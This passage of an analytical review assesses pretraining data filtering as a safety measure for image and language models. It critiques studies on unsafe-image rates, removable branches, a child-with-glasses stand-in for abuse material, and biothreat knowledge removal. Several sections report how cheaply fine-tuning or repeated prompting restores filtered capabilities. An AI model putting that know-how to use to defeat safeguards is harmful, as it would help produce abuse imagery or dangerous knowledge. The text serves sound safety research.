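Contamination increased the rate of unsafe images only on adversarial prompts. On safe prompts, about 1 per cent of each model's images were classified as unsafe, which Friedrich and colleagues regard as classifier noise. The model trained on the most contaminated data had the lowest rate on these prompts, 5 images out of 1,000.

So *q* is not the rate an ordinary user would meet. Suppose that only 1 in 100 prompts is adversarial. The model trained on the original dataset would then score

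0.99 × 0.9% + 0.01 × 22.8% = 1.1%

and the filtered model would score 1.4 per cent, slightly worse, because noise on the safe prompts swamps everything else. A test with 1,000 safe prompts also can't detect small effects. If contamination raised the everyday rate by a quarter of a percentage point, this experiment would probably miss it, but a service that generates a million images a day would produce 2,500 more unsafe ones.

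The paper's 17-fold amplification figure has the same problem. Friedrich and colleagues calculate it by dividing the 20.6 per cent of outputs that were unsafe by the 1.2 per cent of training images that were unsafe. But the 1.2 per cent is a share of all the training images, most of which have harmless captions, while the 20.6 per cent is mostly a share of responses to prompts designed to produce unsafe images. On safe prompts, only 0.9 per cent of the same model's outputs were unsafe, which is no amplification. With no unsafe training images (*p* = 0), the ratio would be infinite. The experiment supports the much more modest claim that the two models' rates of unsafe output differ by 4 percentage points.

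Friedrich and colleagues themselves cite a study that identified this kind of mistake. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared the share of women among Stable Diffusion's pictures of various occupations with the share in its training images. Differences between the training captions and the test prompts explained much of the model's apparent exaggeration of gender imbalances. People who write captions often mention gender when it is unexpected, as in "female mechanic", but the prompts never mentioned it. Women made up 25 per cent of engineers in the training images and 10 per cent in the generated pictures. Among training images of engineers whose captions did not mention gender, the share was also 10 per cent. Across 62 occupations, the apparent amplification fell from 12.6 percentage points to 4.4 when the comparison used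 only training captions that resembled the prompts and did not state a gender.

The benefit of filtering also depends on which dataset is used as the baseline. Friedrich and colleagues say that filtering cuts the risk from adversarial prompts by about 35 per cent, from 28.2 per cent of outputs to 18.3 per cent. Their baseline is a dataset in which they had raised the unsafe share to 5 per cent by adding copies. With the original dataset as the baseline, the rate falls from 22.8 to 18.3 per cent, a reduction of about a fifth.

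### What remains at zero contamination

The model trained without the images that LlavaGuard rated unsafe still produced unsafe images for 18.3 per cent of adversarial prompts and 16.6 per cent of all prompts. Because LlavaGuard might have missed some unsafe images, Friedrich and colleagues discarded another 14.7 per cent, keeping only the images that all four classifiers rated safe, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model's *q* was 13.6 per cent.

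They also argue that LlavaGuard missed far too few images to explain an output rate above 13 per cent, because a majority of the other three classifiers flagged only 1.0 per cent of the images it had passed. Like the 17-fold figure, this argument compares *p* with *q* directly. But in their own results, a contamination rate of around 1 per cent adds some 4 points, so missed images could well account for part of the 16.6 per cent. The retrained model is much better evidence that missed images don't account for all of it. It is unclear how much the stricter filter helped, because the 3-point difference is smaller than the spread among the five filtered models trained from different starting points.

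The four classifiers may also share blind spots. Some of the additional discarded images were probably false alarms, mostly from LlamaGuard. It flagged 12.8 per cent of the training images but only 9.2 per cent of the filtered model's outputs, even though most of those outputs came from adversarial prompts. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images. The Stable Diffusion safety checker matched their labels on only 59.0 per cent of the images, while the best of the three tools tested matched on 89.2 per cent.

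Classifier errors may inflate the outputs' scores too. A quarter of the way through training, the filtered model scored 33.5 per cent, about twice its final rate of 16.6 per cent. LlavaGuard was probably flagging half-formed pictures, such as those with distorted bodies, since the model can hardly have learned more about violence or nudity by then than by the end of training. The final pictures are better, but some of those flagged could still be errors of this kind.

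To test whether the result was specific to synthetic training images, the researchers took 1.5 million real photographs from MONET, which Aubin and colleagues had already filtered for NSFW content. They removed another 0.9 per cent that LlavaGuard flagged. The model trained on the rest scored 23.1 per cent, compared with 16.6 per cent for synthetic images.

The researchers don't establish why. Real photographs may teach a model to draw people and injuries more convincingly, which makes unsafe pictures easier to recognise. Some unsafe photographs may also have remained in the training data, since 6.1 per cent of the 1.5 million were flagged by at least one of the four classifiers and the researchers removed only those that LlavaGuard flagged. The 23.1 per cent shows that filtering real images leaves a good deal of unsafe content behind, but the researchers trained no comparison model on unfiltered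 photographs, so the experiment can't show how much the filtering achieved.

Changing the text encoder made the largest difference. On the filtered data, *q* was 14.7 per cent with CLIP in place of T5-Gemma, and 9.6 per cent with Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP retrained for safety. The fairest comparison is between the two versions of CLIP, because they share a design. The safety training cut *q* by about a third. Filtering still helped, because *q* was 13.0 per cent with Safe-CLIP on unfiltered data. CLIP produced less appealing pictures than T5-Gemma according to an automatic score, but Safe-CLIP did no worse than CLIP.

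In the first version of the paper, Friedrich and colleagues concluded that the remaining unsafe outputs were rooted in the text encoder. They later tested this by computing the average difference between T5-Gemma's output for 400 unsafe prompts and for 400 safe ones, and removing that component during generation. The rate of unsafe outputs did not fall. It was 15.6 per cent before the removal and 16.8 per cent after. In the revised paper, they point instead to the denoiser and its ability to combine harmless things into an unsafe picture. The test does not rule out the text encoder as the source, because the information could be spread over many components. Safe-CLIP's success does not show that the encoder was the source either, because an encoder that garbles a request for violence will reduce violent pictures even if the ability to draw them lies entirely in the denoiser.

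Repeating a prompt makes the filtered model more likely to produce an unsafe image. The researchers gave it 256 of the test prompts 16 times each, starting from different random noise each time. About 2 per cent of the prompts produced an unsafe image every time, 57 per cent never did, and the other 40 per cent or so did sometimes. A user who tries each prompt once gets an unsafe image from roughly one prompt in six, but a user who tries each 16 times gets at least one from more than two prompts in five.

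### Fine-tuning on safe images

Developers usually fine-tune a model after the main training to make its pictures more attractive. Friedrich and colleagues did this to all seven models, using about 3,100 attractive images that all four classifiers had labelled safe. The rate of unsafe outputs rose in every model.

| *p* in the main training (large datasets) | *q* before fine-tuning | *q* after | Rise, in points |
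|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% | 8.7 |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% | 6.0 |
| 5.0% | 25.5% | 29.9% | 4.4 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% | 5.8 |

Friedrich and colleagues emphasise that fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the cleanest and the most contaminated model only from 9.8 points to 6.9. A more realistic comparison is between the models trained with 0 and 1.2 per cent unsafe data, where the gap narrowed from 4.0 points to 1.3. By that measure, fine-tuning removed two-thirds of the benefit of filtering, and the remaining gap is only about twice the sampling error.

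The fine-tuning images contained nothing unsafe, so the model can't have learned forbidden subjects from them. According to the researchers, the model became more capable and its images more realistic in general, so it produced more of what adversarial prompts described. If so, the filtered model could already draw much of this content, though badly, and fine-tuning improved the quality.

Alternatively, the fine-tuning may have damaged the pictures and caused LlavaGuard to flag them wrongly. Something similar happened in a later run, when the original, very long fine-tuning left artefacts in the Safe-CLIP model's pictures that set off the classifier. A much shorter run avoided the problem and still raised *q* by 8.7 points for the T5-Gemma model and 9.4 points for the Safe-CLIP model, so damage from overlong training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Safe-CLIP model kept its advantage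 after the shorter run, scoring 18.6 per cent, 6 points below the T5-Gemma model.

These results apply to developers who don't want to undo the filtering. Friedrich and colleagues did not fine-tune on unsafe images, so their results don't show how quickly someone could teach a filtered model to generate the content that was removed from its training data.

### Training on everything and removing a branch

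A filter discards whole images, including their harmless content. Discarding a photograph of a rifle on a beach, for example, also discards an example of how sand looks and how shadows fall. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead train on all the images but try to confine the unwanted concepts to one part of the denoiser, which the developer can remove afterwards.

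To do this they change the attention layers, where the text influences the picture. Each layer gets three sets of weights, called branches, for safe concepts, unsafe concepts and shared information. A language model splits each caption into two. For example, it turns "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" into "An assault rifle" for the unsafe branch and "A dark object resting on sand" for the shared branch. A caption about a dog goes to the safe and shared branches in the same way. If *x* is the denoiser's working representation of the picture, each layer changes it to

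*x* + update from the shared branch + update from the safe or unsafe branch

The shared branch is active for every image, so it learns about sand from pictures of both rifles and dogs. It never receives the word "rifle", so it is unlikely to learn what a rifle is. After training, the developer removes the unsafe branch and keeps the rest.

In a small experiment illustrating the idea, the researchers treated the handwritten digits 0 to 4 as safe and 5 to 9 as unsafe, and included thick strokes only in the unsafe digits. They rewrote a caption such as "a thick digit 9" as "a digit 9" for the unsafe branch and "a thick digit" for the shared one. Without the unsafe branch, the model could no longer draw a 9, but it could draw a thick 4, even though the training data contained none. Filtering out the unsafe digits would have removed every example of a thick stroke.

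The main test used ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers treated 131 classes as safe, nearly all dogs and related animals, and the other 869, such as coffeepots and garbage trucks, as unsafe. They compared their method with training on all 1,000 classes and with training only on the safe ones, using both an older U-Net denoiser and a newer transformer. An image classifier checked whether each picture showed the class the prompt named. They measured variety with recall, a score that estimates how much of the range of real photographs the model's pictures cover.

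| Denoiser | Training | Safe class recognised | Variety of safe pictures | Unsafe class recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | All classes | 82% | 0.68 | 67% |
| U-Net | Safe classes only | 80% | 0.57 | 2% |
| U-Net | All classes, unsafe branch removed | 81% | 0.70 | 0% |
| Transformer | All classes | 83% | 0.71 | 56% |
| Transformer | Safe classes only | 79% | 0.56 | 0% |
| Transformer | All classes, unsafe branch removed | 91% | 0.60 | 0% |

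With the U-Net, removing the branch suppressed the unsafe classes as well as filtering did and kept all the variety of the full model. With the transformer, it suppressed them equally well but kept much less of the variety. When prompts described an unsafe object without naming it, the U-Net produced the object 2.8 per cent of the time, the same as the filtered model. The transformer produced it 6.2 per cent of the time, compared with 40.2 per cent for the model trained on everything.

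Switching the unsafe branch back on in place of the safe one brought the unsafe classes back, to 42 per cent with the U-Net and 62 per cent with the transformer. This confirms that the branch holds much of what the model learned about those classes. A developer who releases the weights would therefore have to delete the branch from the files, because users could reverse a setting that only turns it off.

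On a larger and messier collection, CC12M, the separation was less clean. The researchers restricted 11 categories, including weapons, children, famous paintings and, as harmless test cases, dogs and jeans. They used a simpler design with only a shared and an unsafe branch. When prompted directly for restricted content, the model trained on everything produced it 56.4 per cent of the time, compared with 5.9 per cent for the filtered model and 13.3 per cent for the branch method. All three figures may be too low, because the researchers told the judging model to reject a category if its depiction looked malformed or poorly generated, so a crude but recognisable gun might not have been counted.

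Sundara Rajan and colleagues did not test whether the removed concepts come back with further training. The rest of the network also learned from the unsafe images, and may have kept enough of their shapes and textures for a new branch to relearn the concepts quickly. Testing with indirect prompts can't show whether this happens, because prompts don't change the model's weights.

The closest evidence comes from language models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a language model removable modules for four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. They trained each module on texts about its subject, removed it, and fine-tuned the remaining model on a small sample of those texts. The remaining model resisted relearning the subject about as well as a filtered model, which had never seen those texts, and much better than a model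 from which the researchers had tried to erase the knowledge after training. They describe this as a test against a limited adversary and expect more data to bring back some of the knowledge even in a filtered model.

Their removable modules also coped better than filtering with missing labels, which is encouraging given how much image filters miss. When only half the training texts had labels, the filtered model ended up as skilled in the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model is after 85 per cent of its training, compared with 60 per cent for the model with removable modules. This is probably because a module that already specialises in virology absorbs most of what the unlabelled virology texts teach. Nobody has shown the same for images, and Sundara Rajan and colleagues found that a similar design without split captions separated image concepts slightly less well than their own.

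### When filtering costs quality

Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering did not measurably worsen images of everyday scenes. They generated 30,000 such images with the models, using captions from COCO, a standard collection of photographs, and compared the results with the real photographs using FID, a statistical distance for which lower is better. The filtered model scored 28.1 and the unfiltered one 27.9. Their scores for matching the caption were practically identical, and their scores for appeal to human taste were very close.

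In the ImageNet experiment, by contrast, filtering clearly made the models worse. Even though the filtered models only had to draw dogs, their dogs were less varied, with recall falling from 0.71 to 0.56 for the transformer. Giving the filtered transformer about as many weights as the model with branches did not help, so the problem was a lack of data. The damage was greater when the researchers chose 150 safe classes at random. The filtered transformer then drew a recognisable example of a safe class only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the model trained on everything.

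These findings are compatible, because the two filters removed very different amounts. Friedrich and colleagues removed 1.2 per cent of the images, and the remaining 7.85 million surely still showed plenty of people, rooms and landscapes. The ImageNet filter removed 869 of 1,000 classes, and with them nearly everything the model could have learned about anything but dogs. The filter in the CC12M experiment fell between these two, removing about 38 per cent of the images and lowering a score for following detailed prompts from 84.2 to 79.3. The branch method scored 82.3, recovering about three-fifths of that loss.

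Even a small filter may do damage that these tests miss. COCO captions describe street scenes and meals, which have little to do with the images a safety filter removes. Any loss would be more likely to show in pictures of the human body, and Stable Diffusion 2.0 provides some evidence of this. Stability AI filtered adult content strictly from its training data, then loosened the filter after users complained and trained the model further. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the looser filter wrongly removed fewer images, and the new version drew anatomy and hands better. The additional training may also have contributed to this improvement.

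A developer who wants a filter to miss very little will also remove far more than 1.2 per cent of the training data. The four-classifier filter did, but Friedrich and colleagues give no quality scores for the model trained on the remaining data. The filter that Creţu and colleagues used for pictures of children removed more than a quarter of CC3M. That share is closer to the one removed in the CC12M experiment, where the loss of quality was easy to measure.

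## Whether a model can produce what was filtered out

Removing every picture of something from the training data may not stop a model from drawing it, because models can combine concepts they learned separately. A model that has seen horses and astronauts can draw an astronaut on a horse even if its data contained no such picture. Some of the worst content also combines separate concepts. Creţu and colleagues split the US definition of CSAM into two, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A dataset could contain no CSAM and still have plenty of examples of each.

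### Joining concepts learned separately

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues studied the ability to combine concepts, using simple synthetic images, in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023). Their model first memorised its training images and then learned to draw combinations further and further from them. Its skill at a combination depended on the product of its skills at each part. For example, a model that gets each of two concepts right 30 per cent of the time would get both right 9 per cent of the time, while one that gets each right 90 per cent of the time would get both right 81 per cent of the time. The ability to combine concepts can therefore seem to appear suddenly, although the model has been getting better at each part all along. By the same arithmetic, a filter that makes a model worse at one part makes the combination rarer but not impossible.

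Some training methods make a model better at combining concepts in new ways. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) describes models trained on four of the eight combinations of gender, hair colour and smile in photographs of faces, then tested on combinations left out of the training data. Models did better if their training objective used continuous values instead of discrete symbols, and if they were given complete information about all the attributes. Stable Diffusion and most of its successors already use continuous values, and developers are moving to longer and more complete captions. Both choices probably make models better at combining concepts, including those a developer would like to keep apart.

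In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on drawings of simple shapes, so that they knew exactly which sizes, colours and numbers of objects the models had seen. For producing new combinations of attributes such as colour and shape, the number of different combinations in the data mattered more than the number of images. A web dataset contains a huge number of combinations, so filtering one out probably does little to stop a model from producing it.

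The same models did badly outside the range of values in their training data. After training on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, they could draw circles with a radius of 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. After training on pictures of two to seven circles, they drew the right number only about half the time when the researchers asked for none, one, eight or nine. If these results carry over to photographs, removing a whole concept should work much better than removing one combination, especially if nothing similar remains in the training data on either side of it.

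### GLIDE, a model without people

*GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) describes a text-to-image model with 3.5 billion weights and a smaller one, with 300 million, that OpenAI trained for public release. To make the smaller model harder to misuse, the researchers removed a very broad category, images of people, from its training data, as well as some violent images and hate symbols. They then tried adversarial prompts and never got a recognisable picture of a human.

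Nichol and colleagues also connected the filtered GLIDE to a public program that uses CLIP to steer the picture towards the prompt. The pair produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery, so CLIP, which had learned from unfiltered data, brought back part of what the filter had removed. They point out that they got pictures of roughly the same quality when they paired the same CLIP model with another public image model, so releasing the filtered GLIDE added little to what people could already do.

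The people filter seems to have worked well against prompts alone, but none of these tests changed the filtered model's weights. Few developers would accept such a filter today. Creţu and colleagues observe that a model that can't draw people is far less general than any existing commercial or open model.

### A security game with harmless pictures

Creţu and colleagues tested a narrower filter, which removes pictures of children. The organisations Thorn and All Tech Is Human similarly recommend keeping images of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow these recommendations. But in an article by Koltermann (2026), *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Creţu complains that many companies that support such measures don't disclose which ones they use or how well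 they work.

The researchers used "a child wearing glasses" as a harmless stand-in for CSAM. Like nudity, glasses change how a person looks and can affect whether a viewer sees the person as a child.

They defined security as a game between an attacker and the model's developer. The attacker may first fine-tune the model. The attacker then picks a prompt and some starting noise, and the model generates an image. A judge labels the image, and the attacker wins if the label is the one the attacker wanted. The label can cover more than the subject, such as a photographic style, a certain age or the likeness of a real person, and a model could be secure against one of these goals but not another.

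For both CC3M and LAION-Face, the researchers isolated the effect of filtering by training models in pairs, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered version. All the models use the design of the first Stable Diffusion models, with a frozen text encoder and autoencoder. The denoisers in each pair started from the same weights and trained with the same settings, data order and noise. The filters had missed some of the children, so this part of the study tests a realistic, imperfect filter.

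Paid raters scored each image from −3 (very confident that it did not show a child wearing glasses) to 3 (very confident that it did). A score of 1 or more counted as a win for the attacker. The average share of wins is *r*, the attacker's chance of success per attempt. The raters also estimated the age of the youngest person in each image and rated its style and quality.

### How many attempts it takes

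From *r*, the researchers calculated *Q*, the number of attempts that gives the attacker at least a 95 per cent chance of one success. It is the smallest *n* for which

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

If *r* is 0.23, the chance that 11 attempts all fail is 0.77¹¹, or 5.6 per cent, which is slightly too high. A twelfth attempt lowers it to 4.3 per cent, so *Q* = 12, the highest value the researchers found for any filtered model. The table gives *Q* for each filtered model and the average age that raters estimated in the successful pictures.

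| Model and method | *Q*, CC3M | Average age, CC3M | *Q*, LAION-Face | Average age, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | baseline | 7.6 | baseline | 7.4 |
| Filtered, prompts from a prepared list | 12 | 15.0 | 9 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, automatically chosen prompts | 9 | 14.6 | 7 | 13.9 |
| Filtered, then fine-tuned | baseline + 1 | 11.3 | same as baseline | 9.9 |

Koltermann puts the extra effort at up to 10 attempts, which implies a baseline of about two for CC3M. Filtering therefore made the task about six times as long, but each attempt takes only seconds. *Q* would have to be in the thousands or millions for the number of attempts to deter anyone.

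*Q* also does not reflect how much older the filter made the children look. Children in the filtered models' pictures looked about 15, twice the age of those in the unfiltered models' pictures. After adjusting for differences in style and quality, the researchers estimated the shift at 7.9 years for CC3M and 7.3 for LAION-Face. A picture of a 17-year-old counts as much towards *Q* as one of a 7-year-old, and raters who were only slightly confident counted as much as those who were certain. Such judgments are hard near the age of 18, so a stricter rule could well have given a higher *Q*.

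The shift in age has at least two possible explanations. The filter may have missed teenagers more often than small children, leaving older examples in the training data. Or the model may have extrapolated from adults to the youngest people it could draw, much as the models in the experiment by Sethi and colleagues could go only slightly beyond the sizes in their training data. The study doesn't report the ages of the children the filter missed, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

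The result also does not show that the models joined two concepts learned separately. The filtered datasets still contained many pictures of children, some of them probably wearing glasses, and the models may have learned the combination from those. The experiment shows that incompletely filtering out one concept doesn't prevent a model from producing a simple combination that includes it, however the model learned to do so.

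### Fine-tuning the filtered models

The filtered models regained almost all of their ability to depict children after the researchers fine-tuned them on a small set of pictures of children. An attacker then needed one more attempt than with the unfiltered model on CC3M, and no more on LAION-Face. The children still looked older, by 2.6 and 3.3 years after adjustment. Raters were also less confident about the CC3M pictures, by 0.9 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 2.4 points before fine-tuning.

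The researchers also tested personalisation, a form of fine-tuning that teaches a model one person's appearance. They found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models in whether the pictures showed a child with glasses or resembled the right child. This evidence is weaker than the rest, and the test could have missed a moderate difference. It used three children, ten pictures per child from each model, and five raters from within the research group, because the researchers thought it unethical to show such pictures to outsiders. Still, there is little reason to expect a filter that removes children in general to prevent a model from learning one new face.

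### A test of perfect filtering

A better detector would leave fewer pictures of children in the training data, so a developer might hope that a perfect one would prevent fine-tuning from teaching the model to depict them. Nobody can build a perfect filter for children, but Creţu and colleagues imitated its effect using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared in November 2022, after the model was trained. The model, including its text encoder and autoencoder, could not have seen the character.

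The researchers prompted the model with the character's name and 20 descriptions of it, generating five images for each, and never got a picture of the character. This is good evidence, but not proof, that no prompt would work. After 100 failures, a success rate of about 3 per cent is still possible. At that rate, *Q* would be about 100, which is much better than 12 but within reach of a patient user.

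After the model was fine-tuned on 200 pictures of Sprigatito, 87 of 100 generated pictures showed the character wearing glasses, according to one of the researchers. The name contains *gatito*, Spanish for "little cat", which might have helped the model, so the researchers repeated the test with the letters of the name scrambled. The model learned the character again but could not reliably combine it with glasses. More extensive fine-tuning raised the number of successful pictures to 85 out of 100.

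The test clearly shows that the model can combine concepts, since it joined a newly learned character to something it already knew. But the model only had to relearn one cartoon character with a fixed appearance, and it had already seen huge numbers of cats and cartoons. Removing every example of a concept might protect a model for longer if the remaining data contains nothing closely similar.

A second experiment comes closer to removing related material as well. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a text-to-image model almost entirely on photographs. They filtered a collection of about 11 million photographs, first with a list of art-related words and then with CLIP, and kept 9.1 million. In a sample of 10,000 images checked by hand, the share containing any artwork fell from 3.15 per cent to 0.71 per cent. Most of what remained was sculptures, logos and installations,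 and there were no paintings. They also trained a new autoencoder on the photographs and used a text encoder trained only on text, so that no component had been trained on images of art elsewhere.

They then fine-tuned the model separately on each of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings per artist, and asked 42 people to compare the results. The pictures were about as convincing as those from Stable Diffusion 1.4 after the same fine-tuning, although they estimated that roughly a third of that model's original training images contained art. Because both models were fine-tuned on the same paintings, the result suggests that training only on photographs had not made the styles harder to learn.

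The filter did make a difference without fine-tuning. StyleAligned, which copies the style of a reference picture without changing the model's weights, scored 0.47 for style similarity with Stable Diffusion and only 0.22 with the photograph-only model. In both experiments, as in the one with children, filtering limited what people could get from the unmodified model, but a small amount of fine-tuning removed most of that limit.

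### What else changes when children are removed

Removing pictures of children also removes much of what appears with them. Creţu and colleagues generated 50 pictures each for "playground", "woman" and "mother" with the filtered and unfiltered models. The filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds with LAION-Face but not with CC3M, probably because 58 per cent of CC3M's images contain no people, so many empty playgrounds survived the filter. Every image in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces at a playground are mostly children's.

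With both datasets, mothers looked older after filtering, and the babies that often appeared with them in the unfiltered models' pictures disappeared, according to Koltermann. The filtered LAION-Face model also drew women and mothers more often as paintings or in other artificial styles. Still, raters were as confident as before that the pictures for "woman" showed an adult woman, and in some cases more confident about those for "mother". The researchers suggest that a picture of a mother without a child is simpler to learn.

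Most of this would not have shown up in the usual automatic scores. CMMD, which measures how much a model's pictures differ overall from real photographs, changed significantly in only two of the comparisons and could not show which concepts the models produced less well.

The main filter removed more than a quarter of each dataset, so the researchers tested whether false alarms were to blame by training two more models with filters that wrongly removed far fewer images. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women no longer appeared more often in artificial styles. But on CC3M, the new filter led to fewer recognisable playgrounds and more mothers in artificial styles, which the old one had not. Greater precision evidently doesn't solve the problem by itself, because even a filter without false alarms would remove images of mothers and playgrounds that also show children.

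### From glasses to abuse material

These results may not fully apply to real abuse material or commercial models. Glasses are a small addition to a face, while CSAM involves bodies and poses, and sometimes no face is visible. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's ability to generate the two could differ, and that they have no legal way to check. A more complicated combination is probably harder for a weak model, so *Q* could be higher than 12.

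Using the stand-in also assumes that the other half of the combination is common in the training data, as glasses were for every model. If a developer removes most adult sexual content as well as most images of children, the model will be worse at producing each. If the two abilities multiply, as in the synthetic experiments of Okawa and colleagues, its ability to combine them should fall much more than it would with either filter alone, but nobody has measured this.

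Filtering might work less well in larger training runs. Creţu and colleagues argue that a billion-image dataset would contain more images of children that the filter missed, and that a more capable model would learn more from them, so their CC3M results are an upper limit on the difficulty. They note that *Q* fell from 12 with CC3M to 9 with the larger LAION-Face. This is weak evidence for an effect of size, because the datasets differ in other ways. After filtering, the proportion of children in LAION-Face was about three times that in CC3M. Friedrich and colleagues found that the proportion of unwanted images in the data matters more than their number. If that is also true of children, the higher proportion alone could explain the lower *Q*.

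The exact numbers may not hold for commercial models, where they could be higher or lower. The fine-tuning results are more reliable, since they agree across children, a cartoon character and 17 artists' styles, and don't depend on filtered content remaining in the training data. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection to closed-weight models and none to open-weight ones. "None" slightly overstates the result, since a difference in age remained, but it is close to true for a concept that people can picture easily.

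### Filtered language models

Research on language models has been more encouraging. Developers want to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and they usually measure that knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless science.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained a model on the rest. They reported a 33 per cent relative drop in harmful capability, with no significant loss on general knowledge, code or prose. The absolute drop was small, from 33.7 per cent to 30.8 per cent on four-option questions. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the unfiltered model had little harmful capability to begin with, and filtering cut the margin over guessing by a third, from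 8.7 points to 5.8.

Chen and colleagues used a large language model following a written policy as a second check on documents flagged by a smaller classifier. The large model had scored best on labelled test documents, but adding it made the results slightly worse. The test documents were artificial and may have been too different from real web pages. Image filters could have the same problem. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would bring the filtered knowledge back.

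In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that contained terms related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. The filtered models scored at the level of guessing on one form of a test of knowledge about biological threats, in which they never saw the answer options side by side. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

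The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific papers about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times longer than models in which the researchers had tried to suppress the knowledge after ordinary training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles did not raise the filtered models' scores, whereas the image models of Friedrich and colleagues produced more unsafe pictures after fine-tuning on safe ones.

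The filtered models could still use information missing from their training if it was supplied to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions whose answers appeared in the summaries of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the summary with the question. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of the subject, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and supplied the text.

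### Later tests with lower costs

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained language models with up to 1.8 billion weights and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. Removing only words and phrases weakened the models' medical knowledge much more, and did less damage to related subjects such as biology. An unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computing to predict medical text as well as the largest model filtered this way, compared with 1/30 for document filtering.

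Document filtering was less effective under fine-tuning. To match an unfiltered model, the largest document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much medical text as a model treated with unlearning, which suppresses knowledge after training. A model trained with the best version of the finer filter needed 13 times as much.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the test with a model of about a billion weights. After filtering alone, the model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical articles, roughly 1/200,000 of its original training text, to predict such articles as well as the unfiltered model did. They then tried adjusting the weights at regular intervals during training to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This raised the amount of text needed for recovery about twentyfold, to 2.1 million tokens, with little damage to general ability. The method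 could in principle work for image models too, but they tested only language models.

In the third study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models to learn patterns in protein sequences, using data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and barely affected their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model, which has 3 billion weights. Fine-tuning on measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed, also raised the filtered model's score on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. This resembles the image models that became less safe after fine-tuning on safe pictures,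 although the unfiltered protein model still scored clearly higher after the same fine-tuning.

Maiwald and colleagues also recalculated the cost of undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* and put it at under 100 dollars of computing, assuming that suitable data is available. O'Brien and colleagues had already acknowledged that their fine-tuning runs were short in absolute terms and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They see the data as the real obstacle. The benchmark and documents they used had cost other researchers more than 200,000 dollars to make, and a collection of truly dangerous information would need rarer expertise.

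For vision-language models, which take images as input and answer in text, the closest evidence comes from *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026). The researchers filtered objects such as zebras out of one model's image training data, removing every pair whose caption named the object or whose image resembled it. The model's language component could still answer questions about zebras because its earlier training text had covered them. This again illustrates that filtering one component's data leaves the other components' knowledge in place, though the experiment was not about safety and did not test recovery.

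### Why the results differ

The table sets the tests of fine-tuning side by side.

| Study | Removed from training | Sign of recovery | Data for fine-tuning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creţu and colleagues | Most pictures of children | People see a child wearing glasses | A small set of pictures | As easy as without the filter, or one attempt more |
| Creţu and colleagues | One cartoon character | A researcher sees the character wearing glasses | 200 pictures | 85 to 87 of 100 pictures |
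| Ren and colleagues | Nearly all art | People compare pictures with an artist's work | 9 to 50 paintings per artist | Level with a model trained on art |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Text on biological threats | Answers to exam questions | 305 million tokens | Resisted far longer than other safeguards |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medical text | Prediction of medical articles | 100,000 tokens | Level with the unfiltered model |
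| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | Prediction of viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | Level with the unfiltered model |

Part of the difference is in what the model has to relearn. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies, such as using abusive language, that require no special facts. They propose this to explain why other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably make language models safer.

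Visual concepts don't clearly belong to either group. A character's face is precise, yet 200 pictures were enough for a model to learn it. The amount of information may matter more than its precision. A biology exam covers thousands of separate facts, and learning one doesn't teach the others. A child, a style of painting or a cartoon cat is a single kind of appearance, and the model can already draw most of what it needs, such as faces, brushstrokes and fur. If so, image filters have a harder task than text filters for most of the concepts that developers want to remove.

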